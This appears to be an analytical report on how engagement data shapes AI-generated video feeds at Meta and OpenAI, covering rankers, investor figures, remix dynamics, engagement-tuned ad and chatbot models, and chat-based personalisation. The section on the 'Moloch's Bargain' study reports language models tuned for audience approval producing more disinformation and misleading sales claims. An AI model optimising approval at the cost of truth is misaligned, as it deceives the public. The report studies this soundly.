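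Cutting the list early saves computing power, but a video the lightweight model rejects never reaches the models that might have scored it as a good match. Past engagement influences the selection even earlier, when the system gathers the candidates.

Meta lists ten of the system's significant predictions. Two are how long the viewer will spend on a video and whether they will watch for more than 30 seconds. Five concern likes, other reactions, comments, shares and shares in chats. The remaining three concern feedback on the recommendation, such as hiding a video or asking to see less of the same. None of the ten is a prediction that the viewer will make something, but the list is incomplete, so the system could include one. OpenAI named remixes among Sora's signals.

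This system gets a lot of information from how long people watch videos, even if they never press a button. To predict whether someone will watch a video for more than 30 seconds, it uses how often they have done so with videos of a similar length. It also uses the videos they watched for less than three seconds, including those they quickly swiped past.

Meta probably uses a similar system for Vibes, though this is an inference. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Zuckerberg said the company was working to combine the AI systems that run Facebook, Instagram and advertising recommendations into one. In July 2026, he said Meta planned to build more apps and use its recommendation systems to find audiences for them. Given those plans, Meta has little reason to build an unrelated ranking system for Vibes.

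A ranker for Vibes would have to differ in some details. Nobody can watch a ten-second clip for 30 seconds unless it repeats, so the ranker would need another measure, such as the share of the clip watched or the number of repeats. Meta could also give remixes a large weight, since it presents Vibes as a place for making things. Less guesswork is needed for clips that users cross-post to Facebook Reels, because the Video tab can include reels and the documented predictions can apply to them there.

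Meta says the ranking system predicts which videos people are most likely to engage with, and also that it first shows the videos it expects to provide more value. These two descriptions are equivalent only if engagement is a good measure of value. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* similarly refers to both what people are likely to be interested in and what they are likely to engage with. Someone can engage with a video they wish they hadn't seen, and of the ten predictions, only those about the feedback buttons could reflect that regret.

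### What Meta reports to investors

Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, said on earnings calls in October 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 that two things drive the company's revenue, its ability to offer engaging experiences and its effectiveness at making money from that engagement. Advertising brought in $58.1 billion of the company's $59.9 billion revenue in the last quarter of 2025, or 97%, according to Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026).

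Li reported the following results for that quarter and for the second quarter of 2026.

| Quarter | Product | Measure | Change | Cause, according to Li |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | Facebook | Views of unpaid feed and video posts | 7% lift | Ranking and product changes made that quarter |
| Q4 2025 | Threads, Meta's conversation app | Time spent | 20% lift | Changes made that quarter |
| Q4 2025 | Instagram Reels, US | Watch time | Up more than 30% in a year | Several causes, including better recommendations |
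| Q2 2026 | Instagram | Sessions | 0.15% increase | One new release of the Reels ranker |
| Q2 2026 | Instagram, worldwide | Time spent | Up by double digits in a year | Largely better recommendations |
| Q2 2026 | Facebook video | Time spent | Up 9% in a year; over 10% in the US and Canada | In the US and Canada, ranking |

The increases of 7%, 20% and 0.15% are Meta's estimates of the effect of particular changes, presumably from tests in which some users kept the old ranking. The year-on-year figures also reflect new users, new features and decisions about how prominently to display video. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, was sceptical about growth Meta reported earlier in 2025. He argued in *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption* that Meta had increased engagement simply by pushing more Reels, and had also shown people more ads.

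Li called the release that raised sessions by 0.15% the largest single improvement yet to the ranking of Reels. Instagram has 2 billion daily users, so if the gain applied worldwide, it would add at least three million sessions a day.

An app can gain minutes by making it hard to leave. If people resent this, they may open the app less often, so counting sessions has an advantage over counting minutes. But compulsive checking also adds sessions, so a high session count doesn't show whether people enjoy the app or struggle to stay away.

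Li said the same release also produced strong gains in reshares and time spent, and called both strong indicators that the system was matching content to users better. Reshares are reasonable evidence of this, because people seldom send a friend something they think is worthless. Time spent is weaker evidence, since a video can hold someone's attention by withholding its ending.

Extra viewing increases Meta's advertising revenue, which is the number of ads shown multiplied by their average price. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta showed 18% more ads than a year earlier and charged 6% more for each. Together, these increases account for the 24% growth in advertising revenue that Meta reported, apart from rounding (1.18 × 1.06 ≈ 1.25). About three-quarters of the growth came from the increase in ads shown, which Li attributed mainly to engagement and user growth. She said Facebook's 7% lift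 in views had led to the largest quarterly revenue gain from the app's product launches in two years.

Meta gives users some control over this ranking. On Instagram's "Your Algo" page, people can type instructions to tune their recommendations, much as OpenAI promised for Sora, and Facebook has a similar tool called "Shape Your Feed". Li reported early retention of over 80% among people who engaged with "Shape Your Feed". She didn't say whether they kept using the tool or kept using Facebook, and neither would show that their feeds better matched their requests.

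### How Meta's position differs from OpenAI's

Vibes and Sora had similar stated aims. Meta said it had designed Vibes to make it easier to find creative inspiration and experiment with its media tools. Unlike OpenAI, Meta did not promise in its announcement to avoid optimising for time spent. When Zuckerberg first reported on Vibes to investors, he mentioned retention and usage, while Li mentioned how much media people were generating. Meta was therefore tracking both creation and return visits, but neither executive said which the ranking favoured.

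In January 2026, Zuckerberg predicted that Meta's systems would soon understand users' personal goals and choose content that helped them improve their lives in the ways they wanted. Altman's principle for Sora is similar, and just as hard to put into practice. The ranking results that Li presented minutes after Zuckerberg spoke were mostly about views and viewing time.

The companies differ more clearly in how they earn money. OpenAI charged for generating clips, whereas most of Meta's income depends on people watching. In a feed with advertising, each showing of a clip is another chance to place an ad. Showing an existing clip again also avoids the cost of generating a new one, so such a feed earns more when a million people watch the same clip than when each of them watches only a clip they made themselves.

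This incentive can matter before Vibes carries ads. Li said in October 2025 that Meta was taking its usual approach on Threads, improving the formats and performance of ads before increasing their number. Meta finished expanding Threads ads worldwide in the second quarter of 2026. If Meta intends to do the same with Vibes, getting people into the habit of watching is useful preparation. Meta may not have settled on a plan, since Zuckerberg told an analyst in October 2025 that it was too early to know what profit margins its new products would have.

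Thompson considered whom the apps were for, using an old rule of thumb that 90% of an online service's users only consume, 9% edit or distribute and 1% create. When he first compared that autumn's AI video products, he thought YouTube's tools served the 1%, Sora the 9% and Vibes the 90%. He much preferred Vibes and quickly tired of Sora. He found the fantastical scenes in Vibes relaxing, partly because everything was openly artificial and he didn't have to keep working out what was real.

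After Sora's first week, when it was clearly the more popular app, he reversed his opinion. He writes for a living and only wants to watch when he picks up his phone, and he decided this had led him to underestimate how much people would enjoy making videos. He also began to doubt the rule itself. Perhaps difficulty was the reason so few people created things online. If so, a tool that turns a sentence into a video could change the proportions.

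One week of use by unusually keen early users was too little to settle this. Thompson's categories also exaggerate the difference between the products, since users of both could write prompts, remix clips and put their friends into scenes. The companies differed in how hard they pushed people to create. OpenAI interrupted scrolling to suggest making something, while Meta had a profitable business built on people who mostly watch.

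Thompson also thought Meta's success had created an opening for OpenAI. Meta had filled Instagram with the most entertaining posts from anywhere, which left room for an app organised around friends. The weakness of such an app had been that most people's friends didn't post anything very interesting. If AI let those friends make better videos, a smaller network could compete without Instagram's supply of professional creators.

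### Zuckerberg's case for AI content

Zuckerberg's plans for generated content extend well beyond Vibes. In October 2025, he told investors that social media had first shown people posts from friends, family and accounts they followed, and that Meta had later added posts from creators. AI would now add "yet another huge corpus of content", he said, which would make good recommendation systems more valuable. When an analyst on the call asked about products such as Vibes and Sora, Zuckerberg replied that high-quality video generation would increase the content available to show on Instagram and Facebook, and should therefore increase engagement.

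404 Media reported that he gave the same history of feeds on another investor call and said Meta would build its AI feeds with the success of recommended content in mind. The outlet, which was critical of that success, had found that Facebook's recommender was spreading AI-generated posts, often engagement bait, from people trying to make money.

A simple model helps to show when Zuckerberg's argument works. Suppose the appeal of clips to a particular viewer follows a bell curve, and the ranker selects the clip with the highest predicted appeal. The average appeal of the chosen clip, measured in standard deviations above an ordinary clip, is

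$$\rho\,m(n)$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between predicted and actual appeal, and *m(n)* is the average height of the best of *n* clips. The value of *m(n)* is about 3.2 for 1,000 clips and 3.9 for 10,000. With a correlation of 0.5, ten times as many clips raise the result only from 1.6 to 1.9. Improving the correlation to 0.6 achieves about the same without adding any clips. But the two terms multiply, so a better ranker is worth more when the pool is larger, as Zuckerberg claimed.

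Extra supply matters more in a long session. If someone watches 100 clips and the ranker predicts perfectly, the clips' average appeal rises from about 1.8 to 2.7 standard deviations above the mean when the pool grows from 1,000 to 10,000. A small pool runs out of excellent clips, and a viewer who notices the decline may stop. Cheap AI generation could therefore prolong viewing even if the best AI clip were no better than the best human one. The calculation assumes that the new clips are as appealing on average as the old ones, and the benefit shrinks if most are worse.

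A larger pool of clips also makes it harder to learn from viewers' reactions. A billion views spread over a million clips averages 1,000 views per clip, but spread over 100 million clips it averages only ten. If 4% of viewers would press like on a clip, there is a 66% chance that none of its first ten viewers will. The ranker then has to score the clip from its content.

Li said in July 2026 that a language model was analysing every public Reel and feed post on Instagram, on dimensions from topic to tone, and that Meta's largest ranking models could identify high-quality Reels as soon as people created them. These systems make a vast supply of generated clips more usable, but they don't change the goal of the ranking. Meta can still use information about a video's content to predict how long someone will watch it.

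Thompson had been confident that more content would benefit whichever company had the most popular distribution channels, but he became less sure after Vibes and Sora launched. He suspected that people might dislike having AI clips mixed in with human ones, though he acknowledged that Meta would have data on this and he didn't. Vibes avoids this problem because all its clips are AI-generated, but cross-posting them to Reels puts them alongside human ones.

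A ranker that scores clips one at a time could miss the harm Thompson had in mind. A convincing fake may score highly because someone watches all ten seconds, yet leave that viewer doubting the real videos that follow. The lost attention then lowers the scores of the later clips. Meta could detect the effect by changing the share of AI clips in some users' feeds for several months and comparing how often those users came back.

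Meta has also added other kinds of generated content. Its Pocket app has a feed of small games and other interactive items that users make by prompting, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Meta's new app is basically social media for vibe-coded games and experiences*. By November 2026, users could also make a video of the Muse assistant's avatar dancing for Instagram Stories, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta's Muse AI can do TikTok dances now*. This seems to take only a few taps and no written prompt.

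Zuckerberg has also suggested that Meta's software could make content for individual users. In January 2026, he said its apps would soon contain an AI that understood the user and could show them great content or "even generate great personalized content". In July, he said Muse Image and Muse Video would open up a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content" and make Meta's services more useful and engaging. This could just mean that people will make far more clips and a ranker will match them to viewers. But if Meta's systems generate clips for a particular viewer, nobody has to write a prompt or post anything first. Software would have to choose what to make based on what it knows about that person. It could do this by predicting which idea would hold their attention longest, even if the video model itself had not been trained on viewing data.

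## Whether audience response reaches the model that makes the content

Remixing can change the character of a feed within weeks, even if the model that makes the clips stays the same. A drift towards crowd-pleasing clips is therefore poor evidence that engineers have tuned the model.

### Popular styles spread without any training

Suppose every clip has a style, and every new post is a remix that keeps the style of its source. Let *p* with subscript *i* be the share of posts in style *i*, and *f* with the same subscript the average number of remixes that a post in that style attracts. In the next round, the style's share is

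$$p_i'=\frac{p_i f_i}{\sum_j p_j f_j}$$

If a style makes up 10% of posts and people remix it three times as often as everything else, its weight in the next round is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, against 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the rest, so its share rises to 25%. Its share then rises to 50% after the second round and 75% after the third.

The ranker affects *f* because people can only remix what they see. If it shows clips in one style twice as often as others, and each viewer is one and a half times as likely to remix them, that style gets three times as many remixes, so even a mild preference for copying a style can lead to that style dominating.

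Real feeds should move more slowly than this, because people also write prompts from scratch and jokes go stale. If half of all new posts start from scratch and 10% of those are in the popular style, that style's share settles at about 37% instead of climbing towards 100%.

Dimson told Sequoia Capital that cameos were one item on the Sora developers' list of ideas for remixing, and that he hadn't expected the feature to work. Once it did, before the app was public, the internal feed was entirely cameos. Sahai said that everything the team generated was of each other, and that this was still true a week later. At first they wondered whether it was a good thing.

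The formula can't explain how cameos began, because a style with no posts stays at zero however much people would like it, so somebody had to build the feature first. The testers were also colleagues, who would find a clip of a workmate funnier than strangers would, and a week gave the novelty little time to wear off. But the episode shows how quickly people can change what a feed contains.

A small audience's response also influenced what kind of app OpenAI released. Sahai said he didn't think they would have launched a feed of AI content that lacked a human feel. The response had this effect through a decision by OpenAI's staff, without any reward model.

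After the launch, remixing continued on a larger scale. Dimson said people had remixed one clip by Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, thousands of times. It showed somebody packaged as an action figure. Peebles spoke approvingly of how someone finds a prompt that works very well, the clip goes to the top of the feed, and anyone can build on it.

Copies also differ from their originals. Dimson recalled that in an earlier internal experiment with images, a duck became a duck on somebody's head, and then everything was upside down and smoking a cigarette. These variations give viewers new versions to choose between, so the clips can end up far from anything the first maker had in mind.

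### How engineers would train on reactions

To tune the generator itself, a company would fit a reward model *r(u, x)* to logged reactions, so that it predicts how viewer *u* will react to clip *x*. In practice, engineers don't maximise the predicted reaction alone, but

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[\,r(u,x)\,]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here π is the generator during tuning and π with the subscript "ref" is the original. The second term penalises drift from the original. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average, over clips the tuned generator makes, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each clip has become. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

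Engineers need the penalty because a reward model is reliable only on clips like those it was trained on. Without the penalty, the generator tends to learn to produce odd outputs that score well by accident.

The ideal solution to this problem multiplies the original probability of each clip by exp(*r*/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. This is the remix rule with exp(*r*/β) in place of *f*. Suppose a style accounts for 10% of the clips a generator makes for some prompt, and its reward is 1.1 points higher than that of the alternatives. With β at 1, its share rises to 25%. With β at one third, it rises to 75%, so one training run has the same effect as three rounds of remixing.

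Remixing changes what people ask for, but training can affect even people who have never opened the feed, because it changes what the model produces for the same request. After such training, they would find the popular style in three clips out of four.

Picking the best of several drafts achieves part of this without any training. If the favoured style appears in 10% of drafts and is always picked when it appears, users receive it 34% of the time with four drafts and 81% with 16.

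### Meta trained an ad writer on clicks

Meta has used the full procedure on text. Its advertising tool includes a language model that rewrites an advertiser's text in several ways, and the advertiser chooses which versions to run. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a version of the model, called AdLlama, on click-through rates, the share of showings that lead to a click.

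The training data came from an older feature that let advertisers try several human-written texts for one ad. The image, title and target audience stayed the same, so a difference in clicks had to come from the text or from chance. The team kept texts that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times and assembled about seven million pairs, each marking the text with the higher click rate. They then fitted a reward model in which the probability that text 1 beats text 2 depends on the gap between their scores:

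$$P(\text{1 beats 2})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

Two texts with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of winning, and a one-point lead raises that to 73%. On pairs it hadn't seen, the model identified the winner about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of its errors come from random variation in clicks. At a click rate of 3%, a text shown 2,000 times gets about 60 clicks, and luck alone can easily move that by eight in either direction.

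A weak reward model can still be useful when engineers apply it many times. The team tuned a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters to raise the predicted score, subject to the drift penalty. They added a second penalty on length because the model tended to write ever longer ads. The score rose reliably, but after a certain point the ads became irrelevant or repetitive. The team therefore chose a suitable version from the training run, using a second reward model fitted to other data and a small round of human judgements.

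For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate a curated set of ads. Click rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama, roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The gain is probably real (p = 0.0296), but its size is uncertain, since the reported standard error implies a 95% interval from less than 1% to about 13%.

Advertisers who had AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, but about the same number of ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked its suggestions. However, Meta's delivery system favours the versions that perform best, so some of the extra clicks may have come from giving that system more versions to choose from rather than from better writing.

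AdLlama also wasn't retrained on how audiences responded to the ads it generated. Engineers trained it once, on the past performance of ads that people had written, and a human advertiser had to select each text before it ran. The paper proposes training the model further on the results of generated ads, so that it could pick up new trends and even discover some. This would be much closer to the mechanism that critics of video feeds have in mind.

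### Ad pictures tuned through their prompts

This costs less to do with images. In *CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) tried to make product pictures that attract more clicks. Most of the team worked at the Chinese online retailer JD.com. Given a product, a language model writes a description of a suitable background, and an image generator adds that background around the product.

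The researchers tuned only the model that writes the descriptions. They had found that changing the description altered the picture much more than tuning the image generator did. Their reward model compared two pictures of the same product and identified the one with more clicks in 58.6% of pairs from a commercial dataset.

Training on clicks alone made the backgrounds less suited to the products, a problem that click data didn't show. Advertising professionals judged whether each product suited its background, and the share of suitable pictures fell from 84.2% to 59.7% over five passes of training. A sporty setting may sell running shoes, but the paper warns that a model rewarded for clicks may also put that setting behind cosmetics. When the researchers added training examples that taught the model to prefer a background for the product it was written for, the share fell only to 79.8%.

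In a one-week online test with more than ten million showings, the improved version raised click rates by 7.4% compared with the untuned model, and a version trained on clicks alone raised them by 5.7%. Professionals checked that products and backgrounds matched before any picture went online, so these figures reflect both the model and human screening. In a separate test with over 60 million showings, adding the new pictures raised click rates by 2%.

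A video app could copy this design. Many prompts are short, and a language model can expand them before they reach the video generator. A company could tune that language model on watch time and still truthfully say that it had never trained its video model on engagement. Users would not notice which model had been tuned, since either way they would type a few words and get a clip shaped by what had held other people's attention.

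### Chai's chatbot picked the reply most likely to hold a user

Choosing among drafts has a longer history in consumer products. Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) explains how the company made them more engaging without changing the chatbot's parameters. For every message, the chatbot drafted four replies, and a much smaller reward model chose which one to send.

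The team labelled the replies used for training by what users did next, such as whether they sent another message or pressed the button for a different reply, so nobody had to rate them. The team then assigned new users to one of three reward models, or to none, and followed them for 30 days.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
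| The user will carry on talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 of every 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30.3% improvement means 13.

The reward model that lengthened conversations most brought back the fewest extra users. Predicting whether a user will send another message favours replies that keep people typing, while predicting whether they will regenerate a reply favours replies they find acceptable. Acceptability seems to have mattered more for whether users returned, so "engagement" covers at least two different targets, even in one app with one chatbot. The margins of error on retention were about 4.5 percentage points each, so the gains of 30.3% and 24.7% may not differ, but both are well above 12.1%.

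Choosing from 16 drafts instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%, but each doubling of the number of drafts doubled the cost of running the chatbot. Slower replies also shortened conversations, by 3% when the researchers deliberately added a one-second delay and by 6.1% when they added two seconds. The company stayed with four drafts.

The paper by Irvine and colleagues is a company's account of its own product, and it is somewhat unfinished, with an X in place of some figures. They described picking among the chatbot's drafts as a step towards updating the chatbot itself. They planned to alternate between retraining the chatbot and retraining the reward model on the latest conversations.

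### Tuning for approval can make content less truthful

Clicks and returns measure success with an audience. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) examines what else changes when engineers train models for that success. El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

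For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions. An audience of 20 simulated people commented on them and voted. OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini played all 20, using a different biography for each. In one method, the researchers trained the writing model on the version that won the vote, which works much like remixing because only the winners get copied. In the other, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. A larger OpenAI model, GPT-4o, then checked new texts for false or harmful content.

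After training on votes and comments, Qwen's social media posts beat the untuned model's in 57.5% of contests, but the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Some of the falsehoods were small. For example, when an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in the Pakistani city of Quetta, the tuned model wrote that there had been 80.

Llama's posts also won more votes after training, but they became more accurate. The researchers repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, in place of biographies. These are the changes in disinformation in social media posts:

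| Simulated audience | Model | Trained on votes | Trained on votes and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Qwen | +139.2% | +188.6% |
| Biographies | Llama | −14.7% | −28.9% |
| Demographic profiles | Qwen | −11.9% | +77.4% |
| Demographic profiles | Llama | −25.1% | −3.4% |

All eight tuned models did better with their audience, but disinformation rose in three cases and fell in five. Optimising for engagement can produce falsehoods, but in this experiment it often didn't. Disinformation still rose by an average of 9.2% across the four cases with demographic profiles, because Qwen's one large rise outweighed the falls.

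The results for sales and elections were more consistent in direction. Misrepresentation of products and populist rhetoric both increased on average with either audience, though some of the increases were tiny. After training on votes and comments, the share of Llama's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or from about 23 to 27 in 1,024. The untuned model's rate had varied between 1.76% and 2.54% when the researchers ran the same check three times.

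The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look tidier than the detailed results do. Its 6.3% gain in sales and 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing come from different training methods. For elections, it pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with rises in disinformation and populism from Qwen, which gained only 2.4% in that case.

The largest limitation is that the audiences were simulated. These readers saw the competing posts without the article they were based on, so an invented detail could make a post more vivid without counting against it. El and Zou acknowledge that real people can draw on outside knowledge and may punish a writer who makes things up. The simulated readers might also have preferred posts that resembled gpt-4o-mini's style.

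In one part of the study, human participants compared 925 pairs of product descriptions and preferred the tuned model's version in 520, or 56.2%. This is good evidence that training on simulated approval can also win human approval. But the comparison covered only one model's sales texts, and participants said which description would make them more likely to buy, without buying anything. The study did not test whether people would reward a false news post, as the simulated audience sometimes did.

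The votes in El and Zou's study did not measure accuracy, just as the clicks in the advertising studies did not measure how well the product fit the background. A quality that the reward leaves out can deteriorate, though this did not happen in Llama's posts.

A video generator tuned on strangers' viewing time could neglect what the person who wrote the prompt wanted. For example, it might add a monster when someone asks for a quiet lake at dawn. That person would notice the monster, but a loss of variety would be harder to spot, since each person sees only a few of the clips that a model makes from similar prompts.

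### What is known about Sora's model

The most direct evidence on Sora is one answer Peebles gave to a Sequoia Capital interviewer in autumn 2025. The interviewer asked whether the app used a fine-tuned version of Sora 2 or the same model that other companies could build into their software through OpenAI's API. Peebles said that OpenAI was at the time offering the models "in the same state" in both.

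This makes it unlikely that OpenAI was tuning the model for the app at that time. API customers wanted clips for other purposes. Sahai mentioned film-making tools, and Peebles named the toy company Mattel. A model tuned to hold the attention of people scrolling on phones would have served these customers worse. OpenAI presumably couldn't see how their viewers reacted, so it would have gained nothing from those reactions.

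The timing supports the same conclusion. The team began work on the app around the beginning of July 2025 and released it at the end of September. Before the release, only testers were reacting to clips in the feed, and their reactions would have made a very small training set.

Peebles' answer leaves several possibilities open. Engineers could have tuned the shared model on engagement and used the tuned version in both products. The app could also have added a tool on top of the shared model to pick among drafts or rewrite prompts. And because Peebles said "currently", his answer covers only the time when he spoke. OpenAI could have used reactions from the app to train a later version, at least until Sora closed in April 2026, and it could still use any logs it has kept.

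Audience response could also reach a later model without data on reactions, if engineers trained that model on clips from the feed. The most remixed styles would be over-represented because there would be more clips of them. In the earlier example, a style that began with 10% of posts would supply 75% of the new footage after three rounds. The model would then reproduce the audience's choices even though nobody had given it an engagement objective.

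Peebles said it was hard to imagine ever running out of video data because so much exists in the world, which is one reason to doubt that OpenAI needed such footage. But ordinary footage doesn't come with a record of viewers' reactions, such as who watched a clip to the end and who swiped past it, and an app's operator can collect one.

Users' tastes had already influenced the model in a milder way, through its training data. When asked how the team chose that data, Peebles said they had thought hard about the best mix for simulating the physical world, but in some cases might make choices to keep the model fun. He gave anime as an example, because people love generating it. Such choices rely on engineers' judgement of what users like to make, not on a reward model or a measure of viewing time.

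OpenAI's larger ambition was a reason not to tune the model for attention. Peebles hoped that later versions would simulate the world well enough to run scientific experiments. He was proud that when a basketball player in a Sora 2 clip misses a shot, the ball rebounds off the backboard, where earlier models might have moved it into the hoop to match the prompt. Viewers might well prefer the impossible shot, and a reward based on their reactions would then push the model away from the realistic physics that the team had worked to improve.

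OpenAI's document on the Sora feed covers the use of reactions in ranking but not how OpenAI trained the video model. Together with Peebles' answer, this suggests that in autumn 2025 engagement affected Sora through the ranker and the people who made clips. There is much less evidence for the months that followed.

### Vibes is harder to judge

Meta first used outside models for Vibes, which made it harder to train the generator on audience engagement. Meta would have needed either the right to tune those models itself or an arrangement to share its engagement data with their developers. It could have added a draft-picker more easily, since that requires only the finished clips.

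Because Muse Video is Meta's own model, one company can now hold the viewing data, the ranker and the generator's parameters. AdLlama shows that Meta also has engineers who know how to connect them, and that it was willing to give the result to thousands of advertisers.

That is evidence of ability, but it doesn't show what Meta did with Muse Video. Zuckerberg's talk of personalised content doesn't show this either, because a generator can use facts about a viewer without having been trained on viewing time.

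### Cost, thin data and slow results

Peebles called video the most compute-intensive kind of content to work with. Sora produced almost seven million clips a day. If OpenAI had generated four drafts of each and kept one, it would have made about 28 million clips a day and discarded 21 million. Training by reward also requires the generator to make large numbers of clips that only the reward model scores.

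Engineers could reduce the computing cost. Sora 2 starts with noise and removes it in steps across the whole clip, so a rough version exists before the model finishes. A picker could in principle drop weak drafts at that stage, if anyone can predict viewers' reactions from a half-finished clip. Choosing between written prompts costs far less, as the ad pictures showed. Engineers could also train on clips that users have already made, which requires no new drafts.

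The shortage of reactions may be a bigger obstacle. Meta required 2,000 showings before it trusted an ad's click rate, and Altman said that many Sora videos were for very small audiences. Dimson expected attention to become even scarcer as more people made things. But Sora's scale offsets this somewhat. If one in every thousand clips had reached 2,000 views, OpenAI would have gained reliable data on about 7,000 more clips a day.

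Those clips would have been less informative than Meta's ads. The ads in each pair differed only in their text, whereas two popular clips may differ in subject, length, who appears in them and how many followers the maker has. A reward model trained on such data might mostly learn that people watch celebrities. A company could get cleaner data by making two clips from one prompt and showing them to random halves of the same audience, but it would have to pay for both clips.

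Every clip has at least one viewer, its maker, who may post it, discard it or try the same prompt again. Chai found that requests for another attempt were more useful for retention than conversation length. An app could collect millions of these reactions a day without an audience. Training on them would be hard to distinguish from ordinary preference training, because they mostly show whether makers got what they asked for.

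Long-term effects are the hardest to learn from. Chai could measure retention because each user talked to only one version of the chatbot. In a feed, people watch clips from many makers. If OpenAI had given a new generator to half of the makers, all viewers would have seen clips from both versions, and OpenAI couldn't have traced a difference in how many viewers returned a month later to either one. To measure a generator's effect on retention, a company would have to run two separate feeds. Without such a test, engineers are likely to rely on quick signals such as watch time, and Chai's results show how badly a quick signal can predict who comes back.

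Another difficulty with a shared feed is that the reward *r(u, x)* depends on the viewer, but when someone makes a clip, the generator has no information about who will watch it. It can only produce clips for an average audience, and the ranker then has to match each clip to the people it suits. If software makes clips for one known viewer, as Zuckerberg has suggested, this problem disappears. Peebles imagined a version of Sora that would understand a user's relationships and how they had grown up. That much information about the viewer would make training on individual reactions more useful.

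OpenAI, which charged users to generate videos, had the most reason to satisfy the people making them, while Meta would gain advertising revenue from a generator that kept viewers watching longer. The social harms that El and Zou describe, such as false claims and harmful encouragement, fall mostly on the public, so they do little to discourage a company unless the law makes it pay for them.

If Meta trains a video generator on audience response, it is more likely to start with advertisements than with Vibes. Advertisers already test several versions of an ad on large audiences, and they can see whether the extra clicks were worth the cost. Jiang and colleagues used clicks because purchases were too rare to give a clear signal for each text, but a company with enough data could use purchases instead. If Meta then used the same model to make clips for Vibes, its training on ads would affect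 those clips too.

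## How chats and browsing reach feeds and advertising

A company needs to know something about a viewer to pick or make a clip for them. Older social networks infer this from what people do in their apps. A company that also runs an assistant has a second source, because people tell assistants what they want to buy or where they are going.

In most of these products, when someone types a question or opens a web page, software condenses this into a short note, such as "likes hiking", and stores it in a profile, usually called a memory in assistants. A ranker, an advertising system or the assistant itself later uses the note to choose what to show. Some companies let users stop this before anything is stored, while others only let them adjust what they see.

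### Why a question can be better evidence than a click

Suppose 2% of an app's users intend to buy hiking boots this month. In a given week, 30% of these buyers watch a hiking video to the end, and so do 10% of everyone else. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance that someone who watches the video is a buyer is

$$\frac{0.02\times 0.30}{0.02\times 0.30+0.98\times 0.10}\approx 6\%$$

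Suppose 20% of the buyers ask an assistant which boots to get for a week in the Alps, and only 0.1% of other people do. The same calculation then gives an 80% chance that someone who asks is a buyer. These numbers are invented, but plenty of people watch mountain videos for the scenery, and hardly anyone asks about boots for fun. Watching five hiking videos doesn't provide five separate pieces of evidence, since a person who likes the scenery may well watch all five. If it did, the advertiser's estimate could also pass 80%.

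Clicks are also limited to what the ranker has already shown, but people can ask an assistant about a tent that never appeared in their feed. When they ask, they often mention a budget, a date or a bad knee, which a company would struggle to work out from viewing history.

Aravind Srinivas, the chief executive of Perplexity, considered browsing the better source. In remarks quoted by BGR, he said some prompts are purely about work and so not personal, unlike what people buy, where they eat and stay, and what they spend time browsing. He has a point, since a nurse who asks about forty medicines in a week probably isn't ill, and a parent who asks about skateboards may be shopping for a child. Intentions also expire, so an accurate note that someone wants boots becomes useless once they have bought a pair.

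A stated wish can accurately reflect what someone wants but still be a poor predictor of what they will watch. Someone may tell an assistant that they want to learn Spanish, then spend the evening watching football clips. A ranker that predicts watch time would learn to give the stated wish less weight. A chat can change a ranker's predictions, but the operator still decides how much each prediction counts in the ranking. Knowing a person's goals therefore helps that person only if the operator sets the ranker to favour clips that serve those goals.

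### Chats in the feeds of Sora and Meta

OpenAI included ChatGPT history among the signals Sora's ranker could use, and users who objected had to turn it off under Data Controls in Sora's settings. The history would have been most useful on a user's first day, before they had liked or remixed anything. For example, someone who had spent a month asking ChatGPT about puppy training could have been shown dog videos first.

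OpenAI didn't explain whether the ranker used whole conversations or a summary of interests. It also didn't name any subjects the ranker had to exclude. Someone who had talked to ChatGPT about a divorce couldn't tell from OpenAI's description whether that conversation might affect the clips they saw.

In *Improving Your Recommendations on Our Apps With AI at Meta*, Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's interactions with its AI features, including typed and spoken conversations, to personalise posts, reels and ads. More than a billion people were using Meta AI every month. Someone who chatted about hiking might then see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or ads for boots.

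Meta compared a chat about hiking to liking a hiking-related Page. This suggests that its existing prediction models use chats as one more sign of interest, without any change to the models' objectives. Meta didn't mention Vibes in the announcement, though the feed and the assistant share an app.

Users can opt out only by not using the assistant, according to MacRumors (2025). Meta doesn't use conversations from before 16 December to personalise feeds or ads, and it did not plan to include the EU or the UK in the December launch. Elsewhere, Meta directs people to Ads Preferences and its feed controls, which let them adjust their recommendations but don't stop Meta from learning from their chats.

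If someone hasn't added their WhatsApp account to Accounts Center, Meta's tool for linking a person's accounts, Meta won't use their WhatsApp conversations with the assistant to personalise their other accounts.

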